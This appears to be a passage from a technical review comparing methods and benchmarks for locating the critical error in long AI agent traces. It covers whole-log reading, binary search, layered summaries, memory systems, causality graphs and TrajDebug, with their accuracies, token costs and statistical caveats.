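Several groups have tested different reading methods on the same agent traces. Their experiments measured the loss from dividing, summarising and searching with real models, whereas the earlier calculations used an assumed rate. Few methods answer questions about a trace better than giving the model the full text. The full text works badly for identifying the exact step of an error, but so do most of the alternatives.

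### Three ways through a log

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the failed runs in Who&When and used three procedures to ask which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive error occurred.

The simplest method is to give the model the task and the whole log at once. The model then has all the evidence, but it has to pick one step out of as many as 130. It can often tell from the general course of a run which agent caused the trouble and still choose the wrong step by that agent.

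In the step-by-step procedure, the model receives the log one step at a time and decides whether each step contains a mistake, stopping at the first step it flags. Each decision concerns little new text, but the model must decide before seeing what the step led to, and a single false alarm ends the search too early. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, its chance of reaching an error at step 30 is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. A small mistake that the agent later corrects also ends the search.

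Binary search starts with the whole log again, but the model only has to say which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half, chooses between its two halves, and repeats this until one step is left. A log of 130 steps takes up to eight choices. If each choice is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all eight are right 17% of the time, and no later choice can correct an earlier one. Halving also separates passages that belong together. In the invented record, the correct first choice is the second half, which contains the sweep, but the helper that loads the test split is in the first half. The model would therefore have to judge the sweep without seeing the helper.

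The table gives GPT-4o's results on the logs of Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents:

| Procedure | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within two steps | Within five steps | Tokens per log |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 4.4% | 12.1% | 19.8% | 43.1% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 33.6% | 7.9% | 14.7% | 16.4% | 33.6% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 44.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% | 19.0% | 36.2% | 34,659 |

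Going step by step looks best for finding the exact step, and reading the whole log looks best when answers up to two steps off are accepted. However, this ranking is based on only 58 logs. GPT-4o judged each log twice, once with the correct answer to the task and once without it, so each percentage represents about 115 judgements. Reading the whole log found the exact step in about five of these, and going step by step found it in about nine.

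Chance would also produce much of the improvement from allowing a tolerance. A random guess is exactly right 4.2% of the time. With a tolerance of two steps, up to five steps count as correct, so random guesses would succeed up to 21% of the time. The true rate is somewhat lower because errors near the start or end of a log have fewer neighbours. None of the three procedures exceeds 21% at that tolerance.

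The other logs in Who&When come from automatically assembled teams and have at most ten steps. When GPT-4o didn't know the correct answer to the task, all three procedures did worse on these short logs than random guessing. They got the exact step right 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. An auditor of a research run doesn't know the correct answer either.

The methods are easier to rank by token use than by accuracy. With binary search, the model reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of about two full readings. Going through the log step by step used five times as many tokens as reading it once. At these ratios, the hypothetical 300,000-token record would take about 600,000 tokens with binary search and 1.5 million step by step.

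Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures. GPT-4o first identified the responsible agent from the whole log, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised exact-step accuracy to 12.3% and used 149,000 tokens per log. The search can't be narrowed this way in a research run with only one agent. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three basic procedures had exact-step accuracy close to zero.

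### Splitting at safe boundaries and carrying notes forward

Cutting a record every so many tokens can separate an action from its result. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, describes a method called STITCH that avoids such cuts. It has four stages:

1. A simple statistical model discards weak trajectories, using features such as the number of changed lines, the share of successful tool calls and the number of tokens used.
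2. A set of rules divides each remaining trajectory at safe points, where the cut leaves both sides intelligible.
3. A language model scores each piece. Along with the piece, it receives a compressed memory of the one before.
4. The piece scores are combined into a score for the whole trajectory. Good pieces can be kept even if the trajectory as a whole is poor.

STITCH is designed to select training data. Models trained on the data it selected improved on SWE-bench Verified by up to 63% relative to their starting scores. That gain is for the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the safe boundaries or the carried memory contribute. It also doesn't show whether either helps a model find errors.

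Safe boundaries solve only the short-range part of the problem, because linking the helper to the sweep 80,000 tokens later would still depend on the carried memory. MemAgent and Mem1, described below, also carry a note from piece to piece, and both did badly on questions about agent traces.

### Summaries in layers

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, shorten each step according to its distance from the step under examination. Their system, ECHO, builds four layers:

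| Layer | Steps covered | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The step itself and its direct neighbours | The full text |
| Local | Two or three steps away | The key decision, in up to 50 words |
| Distant | Four to six steps away | A short outcome, in up to 20 words |
| Global | All other steps | A milestone, in up to 15 words |

*TRAJDEBUG* also works with several levels of detail, three in its case.

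ECHO normally extracts the shorter versions by matching text patterns, such as "I conclude", "therefore" or "unable", rather than by using a language model. If a step contains no match, the program takes its first sentence. This method takes little compute, but it favours steps in which an agent comments on its own work. In the invented record, the helper is far from the sweep, so it would probably end up in the global layer with at most 15 words. A data-loading function contains no phrases like "therefore", so the file path would be kept only by chance.

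Three analysts, each a language model with a different role such as "conservative" or "detail-focused", then judge the trace. They vote on which agent was responsible and at which step, with each vote weighted by the analyst's stated confidence.

Banerjee and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The results are for Who&When with the correct answer supplied:

| Version | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
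|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each step with its direct neighbours | 28.6% | 15.1% | 46.1% | 15.7% |
| Four layers instead | 44.7% | 17.0% | 52.3% | 19.2% |
| Panel of analysts added | 61.0% | 23.2% | 65.1% | 46.1% |
| Agent and step judged separately | 68.4% | 28.1% | 68.8% | 28.8% |

The layers made ECHO better at naming the agent, but its smaller gain in naming the step could be chance (p = 0.40). The test also provides little evidence about long records. On Magentic-One, Banerjee and colleagues ran the first two versions only on a sample of shorter traces, because judging every step separately with its own layers took millions of tokens. The other logs have at most ten steps, so hardly any step is far enough from the one being judged to fall in the global layer.

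Judging the agent and the step separately didn't always help. On the short logs, it reduced step accuracy from 46% to 29%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a model can handle both questions together when the log is short, and that splitting them helps only on longer logs.

The comparison between ECHO and the three basic procedures probably mixes two models. ECHO got 28% of exact steps right on Magentic-One, compared with 6% to 7% for the basic procedures, but it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The token counts given for the basic procedures are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o. The choice of model matters a great deal, since ECHO's step accuracy was only 16% with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku.

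Better summaries may help more than extra layers. When a language model, rather than text patterns, wrote the shorter versions, step accuracy was 44% and agent accuracy rose from 68% to 75%. Token use tripled to 166,000 per log, including about 145,000 for the summaries. Banerjee and colleagues tested this version only on a small sample of shorter traces, so some of the gain may come from the easier logs.

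### Shortening each field separately

*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens long text regardless of its distance from a suspected error. The system first turns a trace into a table with one row per round and columns for the agent's thought, its action and the resulting observation. A language model then condenses only the entries longer than 100 words or 1,000 characters, and the rows keep their order.

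A second agent reads the shortened table, lists the errors in the run and explains their causes. A third combines the findings from many runs into a report, with counts of how often each kind of error occurs.

The model condenses only entries longer than 100 words, so it keeps an agent's remark that it will "now run the sweep" word for word but condenses almost all scripts, configuration files, result tables and training logs. In the invented record, all the evidence about which data the sweep used is in these longer entries.

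Yang and colleagues tested the system on 150 failed runs, 50 each from web research, function calling and coding. Six experts rated its reports and those of Claude Code, which analysed the same traces, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Runs | Claude Code, GLM-5 | TraceSIR, GLM-5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | TraceSIR, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web research | 55 | 65 | 66 | 81 |
| Function calling | 40 | 53 | 74 | 77 |
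| Coding | 57 | 62 | 77 | 89 |

The average gain of 9.7 points comes from only six pairs of reports, because each method produced one report per set of 50 runs. The experts rated structure and usefulness as well as the analysis of errors, and there were no marked error steps to check the reports against. Yang and colleagues did not test the system without the shortening step, so the gain could come from the division of labour or the error counts, and the shortening may even have reduced accuracy.

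### Pointers back to the original text

A summary does less damage if the auditor can return to the original text. ECHO and TraceSIR preserve the position of each step, so a person can find the original of any entry. But neither system's procedure has the analysing model reopen the full text of a step it suspects. TraceSIR appends the traces it cites to its report, but in their structured form.

Pointers of this kind therefore help the reader of an audit more than the auditor. A step number is no use next to a label as vague as "data-loading utilities". To be useful for an audit, a pointer needs a few exact terms, such as function names, file paths and setting names, that a search can match with other steps.

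### Separating losses in storage from losses in retrieval

A system that stores summaries can give a wrong answer because the needed detail is missing from its store or because the system failed to find it there. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes with an experiment in BabyAI, a simple game in which an agent moves through rooms and sees nearby objects. A program generates the game, so it can also identify which steps contain the evidence for each question.

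The same model answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, it received the needed steps in their original form. In the second, it received what a memory system had stored about those steps. In the third, it received whatever the memory system supplied in normal use. Only the form of the evidence differs between the first two conditions, so any drop in accuracy between them comes from compression. Any further drop in the third condition comes from how the system selects and presents what it has stored.

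| System | Original steps | Stored form of the same steps | Normal use | Lost in storage | Lost in selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HippoRAG2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Mem1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A-Mem | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| MemoryBank | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

HippoRAG2 extracts facts from the trace and links them in a graph with the passages they came from. It loses the least in storage and the most in selection. MemoryBank summarises 5,000-token pieces of the trace and retrieves the six best-matching summaries. It loses almost nothing in selection, but this is only a weak point in its favour, because finding the right summary makes little difference once that summary has lost the answer.

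Mem1 answers every question from one note that it rewrites after each piece, without any search. Its second loss must therefore come from details that later rewrites removed or from irrelevant material in the final note.

The earlier calculations assumed that a detail survives a summary with probability 0.8. HippoRAG2 retained 80% of the accuracy available from the original steps, and the other three systems retained 59% to 63%. The assumption therefore looks optimistic for most of these systems, although retained accuracy isn't the same as the probability that a detail survives.

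Even when given exactly the right steps in their original form, the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Questions in this game needed evidence from 11 steps on average. Much of the failure would therefore remain even with better storage and search.

Some systems are unsuited to agent traces. Mem0 stores short facts that a language model extracts. It extracted four facts from a few sentences about a man, including his job and his dog's name, but none from 15 turns of an agent searching a house. These extraction methods were developed for conversations, where most of the text is dispensable. In a trace, a seemingly trivial location such as "toilet 1" may be the answer to a later question.

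Summaries can make some questions easier, though. One question in the game was which object disappeared from view after a certain move. To answer it from the original steps, the model has to compare two lists of objects. A stored summary already stated that the purple box was no longer in sight. This helps only if the summariser happens to record the change that someone later asks about.

### Full text, memory systems and a causality graph

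The main part of AMA-Bench has 2,496 human-written questions, 12 for each of 208 real agent traces. In a sample of these questions, 72% had evidence in more than one step of the trace. Each memory system processes a trace once, before it sees any questions, and then answers all 12 from what it has stored.

Zhao and colleagues compared 15 earlier systems with AMA-Agent, their own. Every system used Qwen3-32B, an open model, which also answered the questions with the trace itself in its prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers for a selection:

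| Method | Recalling events | Causes and conditions | Changes of state | Condensing | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trace in the prompt | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| EMem | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| MemoRAG | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HippoRAG2 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| MemAgent | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Mem1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
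| AMA-Agent | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

None of the earlier systems did better on average than putting the trace in the prompt, although MemoRAG did slightly better on questions about causes. MemoRAG builds a compressed memory of the whole trace, uses it only to produce search clues, and then gives the model three original passages to answer from.

Returning original text seems to help in general. Five of the earlier systems, including MemoRAG and HippoRAG2, give the model passages from the trace and score 0.40 on average. Eight give it only rewritten notes, extracted facts or descriptions of a graph, and they average 0.26. The best of these eight, MemoryBank, scores 0.34, barely more than the weakest of the five. The systems differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

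MemAgent and Mem1 carry a note from one 5,000-token piece to the next, much as STITCH does. Their low scores are a reason to doubt that method, but STITCH's task is easier because its model is told before it reads that it has to judge the quality of the work, whereas MemAgent and Mem1 had to write their notes before they were given a question.

AMA-Agent builds a causality graph of the whole trace. For each step, a language model reads the previous observation, the action and the new observation. It then lists the relevant objects and states and records which of them caused or enabled others. AMA-Agent joins the results from all the steps into one graph.

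AMA-Agent answers a question by retrieving the five parts of the graph closest in meaning to the question and checking whether they are enough. If they aren't, it can follow the links to neighbouring parts or write a short script that searches for exact words and counts them. In a sample of 200 questions, it followed links for 10% and used scripts for 23.5%, mostly to count things across the trace.

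Its lead depended on both the graph and the extra tools. The average score fell from 0.57 to 0.43 without the graph and to 0.44 without the extra tools. Either version would have done worse than putting the trace in the prompt.

The graph could still miss the error in the invented record. The model that builds it receives only neighbouring steps, so the helper and the sweep are connected only if the loading function has the same name in both extractions. The model is also told to omit low-level material such as page markup and routine error listings, but in a research audit such a line may be the only trace of what went wrong.

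AMA-Agent led the full-text baseline by five points, partly because the baseline's input was missing some of the evidence needed to answer the questions. Qwen3-32B had a context window of 32,768 tokens in this test, with about 4,000 reserved for the answer. When a trace was too long, Zhao and colleagues kept its beginning and end and removed the middle. An average GAIA trace, at 289,000 tokens, lost about nine tenths of its text. In a sample of questions, 63% of the evidence was in the middle three fifths of the trace.

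In generated games of increasing length, accuracy with the trace in the prompt fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's accuracy stayed stable. The model's context window is also 32,000 tokens, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model reads long texts badly.

A larger window wasn't enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash could fit every trace in its window and also scored 0.52. GPT-5.2, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.72 without any memory system. On this test, changing the model improved accuracy more than adding the graph did. Zhao and colleagues don't report how AMA-Agent performs on the real traces with a model as strong as GPT-5.2, and the gain could be much smaller with such a model.

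Most of the traces are also short. The 30 traces from GAIA raise the average to 57,000 tokens, but the other 178 average about 18,500, a sixteenth of the length of the invented record. Many of these fit completely in Qwen's small context window, which makes it less surprising that summaries rarely helped.

To check whether methods that give better answers are also more useful as memory, Zhao and colleagues gave six of them to an agent that had to complete tasks in a text game and write database queries. The methods that answered more questions correctly also helped the agent complete more tasks, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98. AMA-Agent did best on both, but beat the full text by only three to four percentage points.

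As in the controlled tests, every question in AMA-Bench specifies what to look for, which an auditor often doesn't know.

### Records of up to two million tokens

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer records, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. A program simulates an agent that has to identify a hidden Pokémon, a character from a game series. In each round, the agent uses a search tool to find characters with certain attributes and makes a guess, and the game replies which attributes were right. The program can run for as long as necessary, and its rules determine the correct answers to all questions.

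Some questions concern one round, such as how often a name appears in its search results. Others require the whole record, such as how often a certain attribute has occurred in the game's replies. A quarter of the questions ask who the hidden character is.

Grok 4.1 averaged more than 50 out of 100 even at 2 million tokens, the longest length it was tested on. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 got much worse beyond 256,000 tokens, and at a million Gemini scored below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30. Open models started with lower scores and were close to zero by a million tokens. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

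Fang and colleagues also added four memory methods to the open model Qwen3-30B: ordinary retrieval, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS. The unaided model outperformed all four at most record lengths. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as records grew. Ordinary retrieval performed most consistently, but at a clearly lower level.

The number of passages is probably part of the reason. Each method gave the model five, but questions about the hidden character may depend on clues from hundreds of rounds, which no five passages can replace. An audit for selective reporting has the same difficulty. Five passages should be plenty for questions about one numbered round, but a search by meaning can easily confuse round 57 with round 75, a mistake that an exact text search would avoid.

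Record length alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Fang and colleagues estimated how much text a model must read to collect the evidence for a question, and compared that amount with GPT-4.1's accuracy on records of 128,000 tokens. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the characters that satisfy all conditions. In the verbose format, it returns a full list for each condition, so there are fewer rounds but longer results.

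| Format | Where the answer lies | Text needed (tokens) | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Verbose | The game's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | The game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the amount of necessary text rises, although the records are equally long. The questions also differ between the rows, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. The necessary text is at most 9% of the record, so a method that selected the right parts could leave out the rest. The memory systems tested so far evidently don't select those parts reliably.

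A model's prior knowledge can hide how poorly it reads a record. With real Pokémon names, GPT-4.1 identified the hidden character in about 30% to 40% of the shorter records. When Fang and colleagues replaced all names and attributes with codes, almost every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. An auditor could similarly assume that an agent used a famous dataset's usual test split, without checking which file the agent loaded.

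### What each method keeps, loses and costs

The token and time figures below come from different tests. Figures in readings are from Magentic-One logs and give the tokens used as a multiple of the tokens needed to read the log once. Figures in seconds are averages per AMA-Bench trace and include the time to build the memory.

| Method | Keeps | Loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | All text that fits in the window | Single steps among many, and the middle if a tool shortens the record | 1 reading |
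| Step by step | The full text up to the current step | Later consequences, and everything after a false alarm | 5 readings |
| Binary search | The half chosen each time | Links between the halves, and the error itself after one wrong choice | 2 readings |
| Pieces with a carried note | The current piece in full | Details that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the note | 6 seconds (MemAgent) to 22 seconds (Mem1) |
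| Layers by distance (ECHO) | Nearby steps in full, a phrase or sentence from distant ones | Paths, values and code in distant steps | 2 to 3 readings, or about 10 if a model writes the summaries |
| Field-by-field shortening (TraceSIR) | The order of steps and all short entries | Details inside long code, files and logs | No figures, but high according to its developers |
| Retrieval of original passages | The exact wording of what it finds | Evidence that doesn't resemble the question, and complete counts | 12 seconds (HippoRAG2) |
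| Causality graph with search tools (AMA-Agent) | Links between causes and effects, and exact search | Low-level details, and links between steps that use different names | 8.5 seconds |

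## Tests of methods that trace an error across distant steps

Finding a mistake in a failed run may not explain why the run failed. Agents make many mistakes and repair most of them, and a run can fail because of one that looked harmless at the time. Several methods from 2026 therefore trace each mistake forwards to its effects, or the failure backwards to its source.

### Repaired, persistent and dormant errors

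Qi, Yin and colleagues counted the mistakes in 50 failed runs before presenting their method, TrajDebug, in *TRAJDEBUG*. The runs came from Who&When and AgentDebugBench, a collection covering a household text game, web research and online shopping. Three annotators looked for steps that were internally inconsistent or contradicted the task or an earlier observation. They found 381 errors in 1,373 steps, or 7.6 per run, although each run has only one critical error. An auditor that found all these errors and picked one at random could identify the critical error as little as 13% of the time.

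The annotators also traced what happened to the 331 errors that were not critical:

| Fate | Errors | Share | Meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Repaired | 205 | 61.9% | A later step corrects the error |
| Persistent | 104 | 31.4% | Later steps still rely on the wrong content |
| Dormant | 22 | 6.6% | The error stays, but nothing depends on it |

In one dormant error, an agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. Each run had about two persistent errors, which are probably the hardest to tell from critical ones.

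These shares are approximate because annotators often disagreed about what became of an error. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.54 for whether a step contained an error and 0.38 for what became of the error. The stated rule was to keep a label only if all three annotators agreed, but all 331 errors have a label. With a kappa of 0.38, the annotators can't have agreed on every error, so they must have settled some labels another way.

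*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026), a larger study, had similar results. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark 3,044 non-decisive errors in 1,828 runs by teams of agents. Such errors occurred in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed ones. When trivial cases are excluded, the agents repaired or worked around 72% of the errors. Two people who checked 45 of the runs found 21 errors that the model had missed, and many of the missed or disputed cases depended on evidence from distant steps.

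Huang and colleagues also tested whether these errors really made no difference. They restored a run to the point of an error, then let the agents continue from either a corrected step or the original one. In a team that answered exam questions, 47% of failed runs succeeded with the correction, compared with 1% with the original step. Some of these errors would therefore count as critical under the usual definition, which assumes that only one step is to blame. However, a strong model wrote the corrections and may have supplied knowledge that the agents lacked. On school mathematics, 42% of failed runs succeeded when the agents continued from the original step, so a failure can also be partly bad luck.

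Errors also differ in how long they stay fixable. *SecondChance* (2026) analyses 30 tool-calling runs state by state. Nine errors were beyond repair as soon as the agent had acted, while 14 were still fixable at the end. In the invented record, the agent could have fixed its error at any time before it reported the score by repeating the sweep on validation data.

After a critical error, later steps can look worse than the error because they build on it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* corrects for this by scoring how wrong each step looks, then adding a weighted average of the scores of later steps that depend on it. A harmless-looking step therefore ranks higher as a suspected error if the steps that depend on it look wrong. This wouldn't help much with the invented record, whose final score looks fine.

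### How TrajDebug follows an error

TrajDebug first has a language model write three versions of every step, with up to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. It prompts the model to copy numbers, file paths, function names and constraints exactly, so the path in the invented helper file would be more likely to be kept than in ECHO, which looks for phrases such as "therefore". When the model examines a step, it receives the longest version of that step and the two before it, the middle version of the steps three to five back, and the shortest version of everything earlier.

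Even the longest version, at about 750 tokens, is short for a research record. An average span in TRAIL has 19,000 to 35,000 tokens.

The model then searches each step for triggers, which are contradictions it can prove with two word-for-word quotations. One comes from the faulty step and the other from whatever that step contradicts, which can be the task, an earlier step or another part of the same step. The model must discard a trigger if it can't supply both. This guards against errors that the model makes up, but it suits contradictions between two passages, and proving the error in the invented record takes three: the rule, the sweep that calls `load_eval_data`, and the helper that shows which file this function opens.

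One mistake can produce many triggers, so the model groups those that violate the same thing, such as one rule or one earlier observation. The earliest step in a group is the origin of the error. For each group, the model decides whether the agent resolved the error and whether it had a lasting effect:

| | No lasting effect | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Dropped | Kept, if the repair took more than half of the run |
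| Still active | Dropped | Kept, if the agent did something irreversible or the wrong content remains in later steps or the result |

Finally, the model chooses the critical error from the remaining groups. It can also name a step outside these groups if it supplies the missing evidence.

If an agent fixed the loader in research code but never reran the sweep, TrajDebug could treat the error as resolved because the code was corrected, and discard it, although the reported score would still be wrong.

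In a 49-step customer-service run that TrajDebug analyzed, a customer with $200 to spend asked an agent to change a flight reservation and, if possible, upgrade it to business class. Upgrading both flights would have cost $408, so at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules require the same class for all flights in a reservation. The agent then spent most of the remaining steps on failed payments before transferring the customer to a person. TrajDebug found 15 triggers and combined them into nine errors, of which four remained as candidates. The earliest, at step 13, was a forgotten $30 insurance fee. The two latest were the payment problems, which arose only because the agent was attempting an impossible upgrade. TrajDebug chose the upgrade offer at step 25, as the annotators had.

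### TrajErrBench and its labels

To test the method, Qi and colleagues built TrajErrBench from 486 failed runs. The 400 runs from τ²-Bench, a test of customer service for airlines and shops, average 29.3 steps. The other 86, from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of difficult software tasks, average 119.7. Three annotators read each run, and a step became the label if at least two of them chose it.

Annotators' agreement on the critical step, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 on τ²-Bench and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro. The second figure is too favourable because Qi and colleagues removed 24 of the 110 labelled SWE-Bench Pro runs, and in each of those 24 no two annotators had chosen the same step. Any two annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining 86 runs, or about 52% of the time on all 110. The removed runs are probably also the ones an auditor would have found hardest.

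### TrajDebug's results

TrajDebug ran on the open model Qwen3-235B. Seven models also read the runs directly, and the table includes four of them. It gives the percentage of runs in which each auditor identified the exact critical step. The average covers seven sets of runs, including three not shown.

| Auditor | SWE-Bench Pro | τ²-Bench | Who&When, Magentic-One | Online shopping | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
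| GPT-5.4 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.4 | 42.8 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.4 | 45.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4 | 52.5 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| TrajDebug | 24.4 | 52.8 | 22.4 | 26.0 | 34.1 |

On the 86 long SWE-Bench Pro runs, TrajDebug was correct on 21 (24%), and the best of the seven direct readers was correct on 15 (17%). The lowest-scoring direct reader got 7%. If the scores of TrajDebug and the best direct reader came from independent samples, the margin of error for their seven-point difference would be about 12 points. On τ²-Bench, TrajDebug beat Gemini by one run out of 400, and on two of the seven sets a direct reader did better than TrajDebug.

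The direct readers also worked with incomplete text. Qi and colleagues cut every step to 2,048 characters and every run to 16,384 tokens, which leaves an average of 137 tokens per step on SWE-Bench Pro. Allowing up to 8,192 characters per step didn't raise accuracy, but this check varied only the limit per step, so it doesn't show how well the models would have done with whole runs. Whole runs would probably have fit in most of the models' context windows.

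Two other results suggest that access to the text matters a great deal. TrajDebug's average on the two TrajErrBench sets fell from 38.6% to 17.6% when it used text cut in this way instead of its three versions. GPT-5.4 also did far better when it proposed critical steps to the annotators before they labelled the runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, its proposals matched their final choice 56% of the time, compared with 10% in the test. For the proposals, it had the full run, the correct specification and details of the failing tests. Seeing the proposals may also have influenced the annotators.

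TrajDebug's filter often discards the true critical step. Across all 869 runs, the list of candidates included that step in only 42%, compared with an expected 14% for random lists of the same size. In the other runs, the last stage could be correct only by choosing a step outside the list. It did this surprisingly often, with 197 correct answers from outside the list and 166 from inside it, so more than half of TrajDebug's successes came from runs in which its error tracing had dropped the critical step.

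TrajDebug used about 1.4 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as a single reading of the shortened run. With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-235B did 40 direct readings, and its most common answer scored 29.6%, so the extra computation explains only part of TrajDebug's gain.

A better diagnosis also helped agents a little when they retried a task. Qi and colleagues gave the agent advice in the same format for a step chosen either by TrajDebug or by direct reading. The agent's task completion rate was two to three percentage points higher with TrajDebug's step.

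### A graph as an index into the log

In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use a graph to guide a model back to the log. One agent explores the log with search and reading tools and groups the logged steps into nodes, each with a short description and the numbers of the steps it covers. It links two nodes when the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected with the failure, and notes what was passed on and what harm it did. A critic compares the graph with the log for up to three rounds.

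Another agent then reads the graph and starts at a suspicious node. It follows the links backwards and opens the original steps in the log as it goes. It may move the blame to an earlier node only if the log confirms the harm described on the link.

To separate the effect of the graph from that of the tools, Bakish and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same 125 short logs from Who&When in five forms:

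| What the model received | Exact step | Correct logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| The raw log | 46.4% | 58 |
| The log grouped by agent | 48.8% | 61 |
| A graph with fixed nodes, plus the log, in one request | 52.0% | 65 |
| The adaptive graph, plus the log, in one request | 50.4% | 63 |
| The adaptive graph, with tools for opening the log | 55.2% | 69 |

The adaptive graph outperformed the simpler one only when the model could use it to navigate. With the older Claude Sonnet 4, most of the gain came from grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, which needs no language model and leaves the text unchanged. Grouping raised accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%, and the complete system reached 54.0%.

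Sonnet rarely relied on the graph alone, answering without opening the log in 1.6% of runs and looking at several original steps in 86.5%. In 61% of runs, the first step it opened was also its final answer, so the graph usually led it directly to the step it chose. Accuracy improved most for errors at step 5 or later, rising from 10.8% to 40.5%.

The system with Opus 5 found the exact step in 17 of the 58 longer Magentic-One logs, compared with 13 for the same model reading the raw log. Bakish and colleagues tested the method only on Who&When, whose records are short enough for a model to read easily without an index, so their results don't show how much it would help on a log of 300,000 tokens.

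### A ledger of changes

*From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes a failed run in which an agent had to recover missing records from a database. Early in the run, an apparently harmless read deleted the only file that still contained the records, and no error appeared. The agent later rebuilt the file and deleted it again with the same operation. At step 95 it finally explained what had happened, but the run timed out.

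TRACE turns the log into a ledger of events. Each entry lists the tool, the result, the files or data involved and any explicit changes, and links to the earlier events that wrote the same data. A program makes these entries, so a link can be as reliable across 80,000 tokens as between neighbouring steps.

The ledger also records which version of a file each piece of evidence depends on. If that file later changes, the evidence becomes stale and the requirement it supported counts as unmet again. This could catch the repaired loader that TrajDebug might drop, because a score obtained with the old loader would no longer be valid evidence. A language model then ranks the events by how likely they are to have caused the unmet requirements.

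Huang and Lim compared several methods on 200 failed runs. The last column divides their total input tokens by the number of runs.

| Method | True cause ranked first | True cause among the candidates | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct reading | 42.0% | 93.0% | 12,000 |
| Direct reading plus the unmet requirements as plain text | 43.0% | 93.0% | 39,000 |
| Dependency links without TRACE's ranking prompt | 24.0% | 64.0% | 2,600 |
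| TRACE | 68.0% | 97.0% | 15,500 |

Adding the requirements as plain text hardly helped, so the gain seems to come from organising the events and the instructions for ranking them. These runs are also short compared with research records, since reading one directly takes about 12,000 tokens.

The runs belong to LongH-Debug, a benchmark that measures distance by dependency depth and feedback delay. Dependency depth is the number of links between the cause and the requirement it blocks, and feedback delay is the number of decisions the agent makes before anything reveals the problem. These measures are more useful than a token count because a long log with an obvious local error would score low on both. However, Huang and Lim have only planned the full collection of 1,500 runs and have no measured results yet for different depths and delays. TRACE's overall lead therefore doesn't show that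 it is better at tracing distant errors.

### BLADE's comparison

The scores above come from different models and different sets of runs. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, compared eight strategies on the same 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and Who&When Pro. All used Jev, a model that chooses between given options and returns a probability for each. The table gives exact-step accuracy, averaged over five groups of runs with equal weight:

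| Strategy | Exact step |
|---|---:|
| BLADE | 57.6% |
| Whole log at once | 52.0% |
| TrajDebug | 51.2% |
| Step by step | 48.5% |
| TRIAGE | 48.3% |
| Binary search | 47.7% |
| ErrorProbe | 41.4% |
| FALAT | 39.7% |

TrajDebug did slightly worse than reading the whole log, with better results on two groups and worse results on three. The version tested was an adaptation without free-form text generation, so the result is better evidence about TrajDebug's general strategy than about the original program. Jev also accepts only 32,000 tokens, although just 22 of the 995 runs from Who&When and the Magentic-One part of Who&When Pro needed shortening. Guo and colleagues developed BLADE themselves, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to it.

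They also removed a major clue from Who&When Pro. In 636 of its 811 Magentic-One runs, the injected error was the only message that differed from the system's own progress record, so an auditor could have found it by comparing the messages with that record.

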